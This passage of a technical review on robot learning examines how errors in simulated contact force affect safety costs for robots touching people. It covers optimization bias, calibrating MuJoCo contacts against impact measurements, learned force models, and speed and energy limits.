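Of the costs compared here, only the peak cost, which uses the highest force recorded, penalizes a blow more than a sustained press. This makes it useful for discouraging impacts, but a single false spike in the simulated force can determine the entire cost. The indicator cost limits the effect of a spike because it registers only whether the force exceeds a threshold, not by how much.

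Suppose the false spike occurs in 1% of attempts, whatever the policy does, and adds 4.4 N to the average excess cost. With a fixed penalty, this lowers every policy's score by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best, although the extra noise may slow learning. With a budget of 1 N, however, no policy can satisfy the constraint. A typical constrained algorithm would keep raising the weight on the cost, and the robot would become more cautious without getting any closer to the budget. The cost estimate is also noisy. Even averaged over 1,000 attempts, its standard error is about 1.4 N, which is more than the budget.

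Real artifacts are spread unevenly across tasks. In the audit by Zhou and colleagues, one policy had an artifact in 40 of its 44 failures on five tasks with thin-walled containers, but in 12 of 146 failures on the other 45 tasks. A policy could learn to avoid shapes and poses that trigger artifacts, even when those shapes and poses are harmless to a person.

Noisy forces can also make training fail. *Contact Reduction with Bounded Stiffness for Robust Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robot Assembly* (2023) found that a simulated force controller became unstable with six contact points, and suggested simulation instability as a possible reason for poor learning. *QuietWalk* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) warns that using noisy force-sensor signals directly in a reward can prevent training from converging.

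Hu and colleagues wanted a humanoid to walk quietly, so they replaced the raw contact force with a prediction. Their neural network estimates the vertical force under each foot from the motion of the joints, and it learned from force-sensing insoles on the real robot. During reinforcement learning, the network stays fixed and the reward subtracts

$$\alpha\left(f_{\text{left}}^2 + f_{\text{right}}^2\right) .$$

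At 1.2 m/s, the resulting policy lowered the real robot's average barefoot walking noise by 7.17 dB. This approach is a promising way to avoid solver spikes, but the cost still depends on the simulator because the network receives simulated joint accelerations, which depend on simulated contact. The insoles recorded 50 samples per second, so a peak as short as the reference impact could fall between samples and be missing from the training data. Squaring the force also magnifies any scale error, so a prediction of double the true force gives four times the correct penalty.

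Missed force peaks lower the computed cost of brief contacts. Software that samples the force every 20 milliseconds misses most contacts as short as the reference impact, but it samples a 200-millisecond press about ten times. A policy can therefore lower its expected cost by replacing a long, moderate contact with a short, hard one. It might also learn to time its contacts to fall between samples, if the samples always come at the same point in its action cycle.

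Keeping the highest force since the last action prevents this. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), a paper on legged locomotion, uses the maximum force over the sensor's recent history in its penalty for sliding feet.

### How optimization finds understated forces

Even if a simulator is right on average, training can favor motions whose force it underestimates, because training selects the motions that score best. Suppose a robot has ten ways to touch a hand, all with a real peak force of 100 N, and the simulator's errors are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 20 N. The lowest simulated force will be about 69 N on average. With 1,000 motions to choose from, it will be about 35 N, though the real force is still 100 N. Similar motions usually have similar errors, so the effect should be smaller in practice.

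Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimization bias. They consider training on $n$ simulators whose physical parameters $\xi$, such as mass and friction, come from a random distribution. If $J(\theta,\xi)$ is the score of a policy with parameters $\theta$ and $\hat J_n(\theta)$ is its average score over the $n$ simulators, then

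$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big] .$$

On average, the best score found in training is at least as high as the best score any policy could achieve across the distribution the simulators are drawn from. Training on more simulators reduces this bias. But the proof covers only sampling error, so if the contact law understates force in every simulator, adding more simulators would not correct it.

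Some policies have exploited contact errors. In *Midas* (2022), a policy trained in Bullet often succeeded in simulated tests while the object visibly overlapped the walls of its container. A policy trained in a simulator that prevents such overlaps did not do this.

Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) had a similar concern in *IndustReal*, which trained a robot to insert pegs into holes. They discarded training attempts in which the simulated parts overlapped by more than 1 mm, and gave the remaining attempts less weight the more the parts overlapped. Using both methods raised the success rate in simulation from below 40% to between 85% and 88%, but neither worked on its own.

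A fixed 1 mm cutoff for overlap wouldn't suit a soft hand, since the tissue in the reference impact compresses by 1.3 mm. Comparing the overlap with the force would make more sense. With MuJoCo's default settings, the hand and robot overlap by 3.7 mm in that impact, but the simulated force never exceeds about 25 N. Tissue with a stiffness of 75 N/mm would exert about 280 N at that depth.

No published case appears to show a policy exploiting understated force on a simulated person. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence about safety costs. It describes policies trained under a cost budget for a small race car and a four-legged robot, using domain randomization, a common method that randomizes the simulator's physics. These policies met the budget in simulation but clearly exceeded it on both real robots.

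Their remedy adds a penalty wherever simulators with different parameters disagree about what happens next:

$$\tilde c = c + \lambda\, \upsilon ,$$

where $\upsilon$ is the variance of the predicted next states and $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. Policies trained on $\tilde c$ stayed within the budget on both robots.

It's unclear how much this would help with a force cost. The method's safety guarantee assumes that the cost function is the same in simulation and reality and that only the dynamics differ. With contact force, the same motion can have a different cost, because physics engines can compute the same velocity after an impact but different peak forces. Simulators that share a contact law and time step may also produce the same wrong result, in which case $\upsilon$ is small despite the error.

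Randomizing the contact stiffness would help more directly. *Mana* (2026), on robot hands using tools, reports that randomizing force-related parameters made policies less sensitive to modeling errors. If training allows no violations and varies stiffness from one tenth to ten times that of the reference hand, the stiffest hand limits the speed to 0.44 m/s. If training instead limits the average cost, low costs on soft hands can offset violations on stiff ones.

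### When margins make the error harmless

One could argue that these errors pose little practical danger, because researchers often set thresholds far below the injury limits, as in the handover and GentleHumanoid projects, and their robots move slowly under compliant control. The handover robot kept its force on real hands below 10 N.

The skeptic is partly right. The 280 N limit is 5.6 times the handover project's 50 N threshold, so the simulated hand could be 31 times too soft before a permitted impact reached the limit. With MuJoCo's default settings, the permitted impact on the free reference hand would be about 200 N, which is acceptable. But with hard contact at 60 steps per second, a common simulator setting, it would be about 310 N, slightly over the limit.

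A separate speed limit is more reliable because it does not depend on the simulated force. At 0.25 m/s, the spring formula gives 50 N for the free reference hand and 153 N for the clamped one. Engineers can also put speed directly into the reward. *Learning Quiet Walking for a Small Home Robot* (2025) penalizes the speed at which the feet of Sony's robot dog aibo touch the ground, because this speed correlates with the sound of footsteps. According to Hu and colleagues, developers of such methods report a trade-off between quietness and robustness.

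A speed penalty ignores mass, so it penalizes a light fingertip and a heavy forearm equally at the same speed. For brief impacts, an engineer could use $v\sqrt{\mu k}$ at first touch as the force in the cost, where $v$ is the relative speed, $\mu$ the reduced mass and $k$ the contact stiffness. This avoids the contact solver, but the engineer still has to choose $k$, and the formula has its own errors.

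Compliant control limits how hard the motors can push. Noseworthy and colleagues capped the force their assembly robot's controller could command at 6.4 to 20 N. They note that *IndustReal*-style policies train with controller settings that allow about 3 N but run on the real robot with settings that allow 15 N or more. In their tests of that approach, peak force averaged 20 to 22 N. The controller can therefore change the real force severalfold even if the contact model is perfect.

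*Tune to Learn* (2026) found that stiffer controllers had larger errors when policies moved from simulation to a real robot, though it measured motion in reaching tasks, not force. But a more compliant controller does little to change the force peak in the first milliseconds of an impact, because the arm's moving mass causes that peak.

When Noseworthy and colleagues varied the controller's stiffness on the real robot, policies that received force measurements kept the average contact force low, while policies without them often exceeded the 7.5 N threshold at higher stiffness. This suggests that a policy can correct for some errors by responding to the real force. However, their policy acted only once every 67 milliseconds or so, which is usually too slow to respond during the reference impact of about 8 milliseconds.

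Yang and colleagues avoid simulated force magnitudes. Their policy learns in simulation which directions need a firm push and which need compliance, and a person sets the stiffness and target force on the real robot. The policy succeeded in 95% of undisturbed trials across four tasks.

Accurate simulated force probably matters less for slow, light tasks with an independent limit on speed or motor force, where much of the protection comes from that limit rather than the force cost. It matters more when a robot has to work near the limit, for example to lift a person's arm or move quickly in a shared workspace, because a large safety margin would prevent it from doing the job.

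### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to train the same policy under different contact stiffnesses or solver settings and then measure the force of the real robot's impacts on a person or a human-like device. Several come close:

- *Contact Reduction with Bounded Stiffness* trained insertion policies with different numbers of simulated contact points and tested some on a real robot. A policy trained with two points failed to transfer, possibly because its simulated forces were inaccurate, while one trained with four points succeeded every time. The reported outcome is task success.
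- *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which eight of ten policies trained with the best-matching simulation model achieved a real grasp. None of those trained with the worst model did.
- *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) softened the ground by raising MuJoCo's time constant to 0.1 seconds, but only when testing finished policies in simulation.
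- Noseworthy and colleagues measured real forces for policies trained with and without randomized physics. Average peak forces differed by less than 1.2 N on all three main tasks. They randomized friction and controller settings in those tasks, not contact stiffness.

The missing experiment could use existing hardware. Svarny and colleagues used a commercial measuring device whose spring has a stiffness of 75 N/mm, the same as the reference hand. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* reports that this model measures forces from 20 to 500 N, 1,000 times a second, with an error of up to 3 N. That study also used a purpose-built sliding rig for contacts in which the struck body can recoil. The rig's moving mass is about 5.3 kg, closer to a whole arm than to a loose hand.

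A researcher could train a robot to touch this device as quickly as possible, with a force threshold of 140 N and no allowed violations. Only the simulated contact would change between training runs. For a robot with an effective mass of 5 kg, the earlier formulas predict these results:

| Simulated contact | Learned contact speed | Real peak force |
|---|---|---|
| Spring, 300 N/mm | 0.16 m/s | 70 N |
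| Spring, 75 N/mm | 0.32 m/s | 140 N |
| Spring, 19 N/mm | 0.64 m/s | 280 N |
| Hard contact, 1 ms steps | 0.05 m/s | 24 N |
| Hard contact, 16 ms steps | 0.87 m/s | 380 N |

All five forces are within the device's range. The spring simulations would need time steps well below a millisecond to keep the solver from adding its own error, and the model should include any padding on the device. Each setting would need several training runs, because two policies trained with identical settings can differ. The real robot should run first without an extra speed limit or force feedback, then with each of them. If the measured forces follow the table only without these protections, the skeptic's margins work. If the forces hardly differ even without the protections, the policies aren't exploiting the error as the argument predicts.

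## Calibrating simulated force against real measurements

Calibration is the most direct way to reduce these errors. An engineer has the real robot strike a force-measuring device, repeats the strike in simulation, and adjusts the simulated contact until the two forces agree. Researchers have published every part of this procedure, but nobody appears to have completed the whole procedure at impact speed for a physics engine used in robot learning. He et al. came closest, using slow pushes on a manikin.

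### From the first strike to the final test

The measuring device takes the place of the body part. *Modeling Human–Robot Impact Dynamics in Collaborative Applications* (2026) describes one that follows ISO/PAS 5672. Swapping its springs varies its stiffness between 10 and 150 N/mm, the range that TS 15066 gives for different body regions.

It helps to test the device without the robot first. The same study dropped weights of 22 to 41 g onto it from 4 and 7 cm. A model in which the weight and the device's top plate move together after impact gave forces 41 to 55% too low, while a model of a perfectly elastic impact came within about 15%. The plate may be the cause of the low forces, although the study treats them as a failure of the TS 15066 model. A plate of about 80 g would explain both ends of the range. With a 3 kg robot, the same plate would change the force by only about 1%.

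Next, the robot strikes the device at several speeds and in several poses, repeating each strike. The engineer records the force at least 1,000 times a second, along with the speed at first touch and the compression. The spread between repeats shows how reliable a single measurement is. When Svarny and colleagues repeated each strike of a UR10e arm three times, the standard deviation averaged 1.1 N. In the 60 strikes by Rustler and colleagues, all at 0.4 m/s, it was 44 N. They attribute this spread to off-centre strikes and to variation in when the stop command took effect.

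Using the robot's own force estimate instead of a measuring device is risky. *IROS 2022 Experiment Description* compares the two for a Franka Panda arm striking a device set up to mimic a forehead. At 0.04 m/s, the robot estimated a peak force of 13 N and the device measured 16 N. At 0.25 m/s, the robot estimated 74 N and the device measured 142 N, so no single correction factor would fix both estimates.

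The simulated replay has to include the robot's reaction to the collision, because that also affects the peak force. *Modeling the Contact Force in Constrained Human–Robot Collisions* (Herbster, Behrens and Elkmann, 2023) divides a clamping collision into two phases. In the first, the controller keeps trying to hold the robot's speed. In the second, which starts once the force or torque passes a threshold, the robot brakes, and the distance it covers while braking determines the peak force. A hand with a stiffness of 75 N/mm reaches 280 N after 3.7 mm of compression, which takes 15 milliseconds at 0.25 m/s.

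In the Panda tests, the peak force on the forehead setting varied with how the robot responded to contact, from 74 to 97 N at 0.15 m/s but only from 139 to 150 N at 0.25 m/s. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* also reports that, of two stop settings, the one that was gentler at low speed was rougher above 0.30 m/s. If the simulated robot reacts differently from the real one, the fit will hide the difference by changing the contact stiffness to compensate.

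The fit itself searches for the stiffness $k$, damping $c$ and exponent $n$ that minimise the squared difference between the measured and simulated force curves:

$$\min_{k,\,c,\,n} \; \sum_i \sum_t \big(F_i^{\text{meas}}(t) - F_i^{\text{sim}}(t)\big)^2 ,$$

where $i$ runs over the strikes and $t$ over the readings in each strike. The simulated force needs the same filter as the measured one. Finally, the engineer tests the result on speeds, poses and body regions that played no part in the fit.

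### Why motion leaves stiffness undetermined

For an undamped spring, the peak force and the duration of the contact are

$$F_{\text{peak}} = v\sqrt{\mu k}, \qquad t_c = \pi\sqrt{\mu/k} .$$

The product of peak force and contact duration is $\pi\mu v$, which doesn't contain the stiffness. In the reference impact, a hand with four times the stiffness would receive a peak force of 200 N for 4.2 milliseconds instead of 100 N for 8.4, but the robot and the hand would separate at the same speeds. A fit to those speeds therefore determines the impulse but not the stiffness, which is why Acosta and colleagues found that stiffness had so little effect on their cube tosses.

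A force curve provides up to three estimates of the stiffness:

$$k = \frac{F_{\text{peak}}^2}{\mu v^2}, \qquad k = \frac{\pi^2 \mu}{t_c^2}, \qquad k = \frac{F_{\text{peak}}}{x_{\max}} ,$$

where $x_{\max}$ is the greatest compression. The first two depend on the reduced mass. Against a fixed device, this equals the robot's effective mass. The two ways of calculating that mass differed by a factor of 1.9 for one Franka arm, and the first two estimates would differ by the same factor. The third needs no mass, so recording the compression is well worth the trouble. If the three estimates disagree even with the right mass, the contact is not a simple spring, or the robot's reaction has affected the force.

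Matching the peak at one speed is not enough either, since many combinations of stiffness, damping and exponent give the same peak. The Panda measurements show what can go wrong at other speeds. These are the mean peak forces over ten trials when the robot responded to contact by yielding:

| Speed | Abdomen setting | Calf setting | Forehead setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 m/s | 12 N | 14 N | 16 N |
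| 0.08 m/s | 21 N | 29 N | 44 N |
| 0.15 m/s | 40 N | 64 N | 97 N |
| 0.25 m/s | 67 N | 121 N | 142 N |

With a linear spring, force is proportional to speed. A linear spring fitted to the slowest forehead strike would predict 101 N at 0.25 m/s, 29% too low. Fitting it to the strike at 0.15 m/s instead would give 162 N, 14% too high. The pad and the robot's reaction probably both contribute to these errors, and strikes at a single speed could not separate their effects.

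### Contact models on an impact rig

The 2026 study used its device to compare contact models. A KUKA iiwa arm struck the device in four postures and a range of speeds, with the springs and pad set to represent the forehead, face, neck, chest or back. The researchers then fitted the Hunt–Crossley model to the measured forces.

The damping was negligible. The fitted restitution coefficient was above 0.94, so the robot and device separated almost as fast as they had met. Without damping, the model reduces to the Hertz form, $F = k x^n$. The fitted exponent was between 0.98 and 1.13, close to the value of 1 for a linear spring, and the fitted stiffness was within about 10% of the standard's value for each region.

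The fit largely recovered the behavior of the device's nearly linear metal springs, which is good evidence that the fitting method works but weak evidence about people. Living tissue would probably absorb more energy and stiffen more than the springs do.

The standard formula overestimated peak forces when it used half the robot's moving mass as the effective mass. An effective mass that depends on the arm's posture gave more realistic values.

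The study also trained machine-learning models on the measurements. The best models for predicting peak force were a support vector machine, with a root-mean-square error of 14.4 N, and a decision tree, with 17.0 N, compared with 36.1 N for linear regression. These results make the models look better than they are, because all three take the maximum compression as an input. Multiplying compression by stiffness gives the force for a spring of known stiffness, and the maximum compression is known only after the collision.

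Another decision tree avoids this by using only the contact speed and three joint angles. Its typical error was 23.4 N, which is still small enough to be useful for a limit of 280 N. But the cross-validation split the data at random, so strikes from the same four postures probably appeared in both training and testing. The result is therefore little evidence of how accurate the tree would be for postures that were not measured.

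### A worked fit in MuJoCo

MuJoCo's documentation presents its adjustable soft contacts as an advantage for fitting a model to data. The spring term in the engine's approximate force law is $\mu x/(T^2\zeta^2)$. It matches the 75 N/mm hand of the reference impact when

$$T\zeta = \sqrt{\mu/k} = \sqrt{0.536/75\,000} \approx 2.7 \text{ ms} .$$

At the default damping ratio $\zeta = 1$, the time constant $T$ is therefore 2.7 milliseconds. MuJoCo requires $T$ to be at least twice the time step, so the time step can be at most about 1.3 milliseconds.

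That setting gives the right stiffness but the wrong force, because the default damping is far too strong for a springy contact. The next table compares it with two others. The last row uses a damping ratio of 0.02, which corresponds to a restitution coefficient of about 0.94. The peak forces hold for very short time steps and the default impedance.

| What the setting matches | $T$ | $\zeta$ | Stiffness | Peak force | Longest step allowed |
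|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiffness only | 2.7 ms | 1 | 75 N/mm | 190 N | 1.3 ms |
| Peak force only | 5 ms | 1 | 21 N/mm | 101 N | 2.5 ms |
| Stiffness, peak force and rebound | 134 ms | 0.02 | 75 N/mm | 98 N | 67 ms |

The two-step rule also fails in the last row. It depends only on $T$, which grows as the damping ratio falls, so it would allow a step eight times as long as the entire contact. Keeping the step below half of $T\zeta$, which is again 1.3 milliseconds, is safer. That still gives only about six steps per contact, so an engineer should check whether a shorter step changes the peak.

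In the direct format, the same fit is `solref = "-140000 -15"`. This format also avoids the averaging that softens a calibrated hand when it touches an uncalibrated gripper. If either body uses the direct format, MuJoCo takes the smaller of each pair of numbers, so a gripper left at the default 0.02 and 1 doesn't affect the result. If both bodies use it, the contact takes the higher stiffness and the higher damping.

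Fitting the simulation to a 5 kg robot striking the rigidly mounted device gives a stiffness number of about 15,000, the same as for a clamped hand. If the engineer uses that number unchanged for a free hand, the contact stiffness is only 8 N/mm, and the reference impact peaks at 33 N instead of 100 N. To correct this, the engineer has to multiply the number by the ratio of the reduced masses, about 9.3.

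### Force models trained on real strikes

Some researchers skip the contact solver and predict peak force with models trained on measured strikes. In *A Boosted Decision Tree Approach for a Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Kovincic, Gattringer and colleagues (2020) trained a decision-tree model on strikes by a UR10e. They call the method physics-guided because a simple impact model supplies the inputs. The predictions had a relative error below 9%, but they are valid only when the robot's tip comes down vertically on the back of a hand.

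The purpose was to spare companies from repeating all their force measurements whenever they change a workspace. A later paper by Kovincic, Gattringer and colleagues, *Physics Guided Machine Learning Approach to Safe Quasi-Static Impact Situations*, combines several models and uses interpolation to cover conditions between the measured ones. For a pick-and-place task, it maps the highest safe speed at each point in part of the workspace.

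Such a model may need few measurements. Svarny and colleagues fitted a formula for peak force to 27 combinations of speed, distance from the robot's base, and height, then tested it at speeds and positions they had not used in the fit.

| Robot and setting | Mean underestimate | Largest underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| UR10e | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| KUKA iiwa, 30 N m torque limit | 2.6% | 9.3% |
| KUKA iiwa, 10 N m torque limit | 2.0% | 5.8% |

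The TS 15066 formula underestimated the force at some positions of the same arm and overestimated it at others. For the UR10e at 0.3 m/s, it gives 318 N at every position, while the fitted formula gives about 386 N at a low point 0.7 m from the base and 239 N at a higher point 0.8 m away.

A force cost could use such a model in place of the simulated contact force, taking the speed and position at first touch as inputs. But a learning policy may leave the measured range. Svarny and colleagues measured speeds from 0.2 to 0.4 m/s and don't expect their model to transfer to other robots, directions or contact sites. At the low point above, their UR10e formula would predict 364 N at 1 m/s but only 28 N at 1.5 m/s, so a policy trained against it could learn to hit someone at very high speed to reduce the predicted force. Any such model needs a hard limit that keeps the policy within the measured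 speeds.

Rustler and colleagues used 60 strikes to test the standard formula rather than a learned model. They call its estimates of 175 and 210 N conservative because the device measured only 98 N on average, but the estimates may not be conservative for every strike. If the forces were normally distributed, about 14% would exceed 175 N and a third would exceed the 140 N limit after the researchers' correction for the foam on the device. Some of the variation in measured force is measurement error, so the real fractions could be smaller.

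The padding may explain much of the gap between formula and measurement. The foam was 30 mm thick, and the arm wore soft sensor pads. The formula would give the measured 98 N if the stiffness were 24 N/mm instead of 75. Svarny and colleagues used the same model of arm and device without the foam or the pads. At 0.4 m/s, their fitted formula gives over 300 N even at the more favourable of the two points. The poses and stopping behaviour differed too, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that the 98 N applies to a padded robot hitting a padded device, so a simulation without the padding shouldn't reproduce it.

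Rustler and colleagues also set the parameters of their PyBullet scene to match reality as closely as they could. When the robot stopped at every touch, the task took about 11.5 seconds in simulation and 14.5 seconds in reality. They suspect the physics of the hanging buckets caused the difference.

### Randomised stiffness and learned corrections

An engineer who can't calibrate can vary the contact stiffness during training, so that the policy is trained on many possible hands. This assumes that the real stiffness lies within the range and that the contact law is otherwise right. It also reduces the robot's speed if training allows no violations, because the robot must then move slowly enough for the stiffest hand. A range that extends 10% above the true value reduces speed by 5%, while one that extends to ten times the true value reduces it by 68%. Measurements justify a narrower range,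 so randomisation works well in combination with calibration.

The distribution used to sample stiffness also matters. In MuJoCo, stiffness scales with the inverse square of the time constant. If training samples the time constant uniformly between 2 and 20 milliseconds, stiffness varies a hundredfold, but only 11% of the samples have at least a quarter of the maximum stiffness, so the policy would train mostly on soft hands. Sampling the logarithm of the stiffness uniformly avoids this.

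A learned correction is a model that takes the simulated force as input and predicts its error. It is trained on pairs of simulated and measured strikes. No published study appears to have applied one to a force cost for human contact. The walking project by Hu and colleagues is related, but its network predicts force from joint motion instead of correcting the physics engine's value.

Calibration assumes that the real force can be recovered from the simulated one, which isn't always true. With MuJoCo's default settings, the earlier 1.5 m/s blow to a free hand produces 76 N instead of 301 N. A clamping contact at 0.16 m/s also produces about 76 N, but the spring formula gives 98 N. A correction based only on the simulated force would give both contacts about the same result. Separating them would also require the speed and the effective masses, and with those an engineer could use a direct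 force model instead.

### Safety margins, speed limits and energy limits

Lowering the threshold is simpler, but it requires evidence for how large the margin should be. Svarny and colleagues suggest adding 10% to every predicted force, which is equivalent to lowering a 280 N threshold to 255 N. For the KUKA arm with the higher torque limit, this barely covers the largest underestimate of 9.3%. A 10% margin would be far too small for an uncalibrated simulator that understates some forces fourfold.

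With a speed limit, there is no need to predict the force during training, although someone still has to choose the speed. The robot also needs room to stop. When Rustler and colleagues' arm hit a bucket that was free to move at 0.6 m/s, it traveled a median of 1.5 cm between contact and standstill. Pushing 1.5 cm into a clamped hand with a stiffness of 75 N/mm would take more than 1,100 N, if the robot could supply it.

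Energy limits have some support in the standards. As Zanella and colleagues point out, TS 15066 itself links its pain and injury thresholds to the energy transferred in a transient contact. For a linear spring, the link is

$$E = \frac{F_{\text{lim}}^2}{2k}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad F = \sqrt{2kE} .$$

Converting an energy limit to a force in newtons requires a stiffness. The next table does this for the 0.30 J limit in the handover shield of Mulkana and colleagues, assuming that a clamped body part absorbs all of the energy.

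| Contact stiffness | Peak force from 0.30 J | Energy that produces 140 N |
|---|---|---|
| 10 N/mm | 77 N | 0.98 J |
| 75 N/mm | 212 N | 0.13 J |
| 150 N/mm | 300 N | 0.07 J |

The same energy limit allows almost four times as much force on the stiffest body region as on the softest. If the body part can recoil, less of the robot's kinetic energy goes into the tissue, so the limit is more conservative. If the motors keep pushing after contact, they add energy that a limit on kinetic energy doesn't include.

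Collisions with nearly the same peak force can also differ widely in the total energy exchanged during contact. In the Panda tests at 0.25 m/s on the forehead setting, peak force was 150 N when the robot stopped and 148 N when it retracted its joints. The energy exchanged, counting flow in both directions, was 0.32 J for the stop and 0.14 J for the retraction. A cost based on that energy would penalise the stop more than twice as heavily, while a peak-force cost would treat the two as nearly equal.
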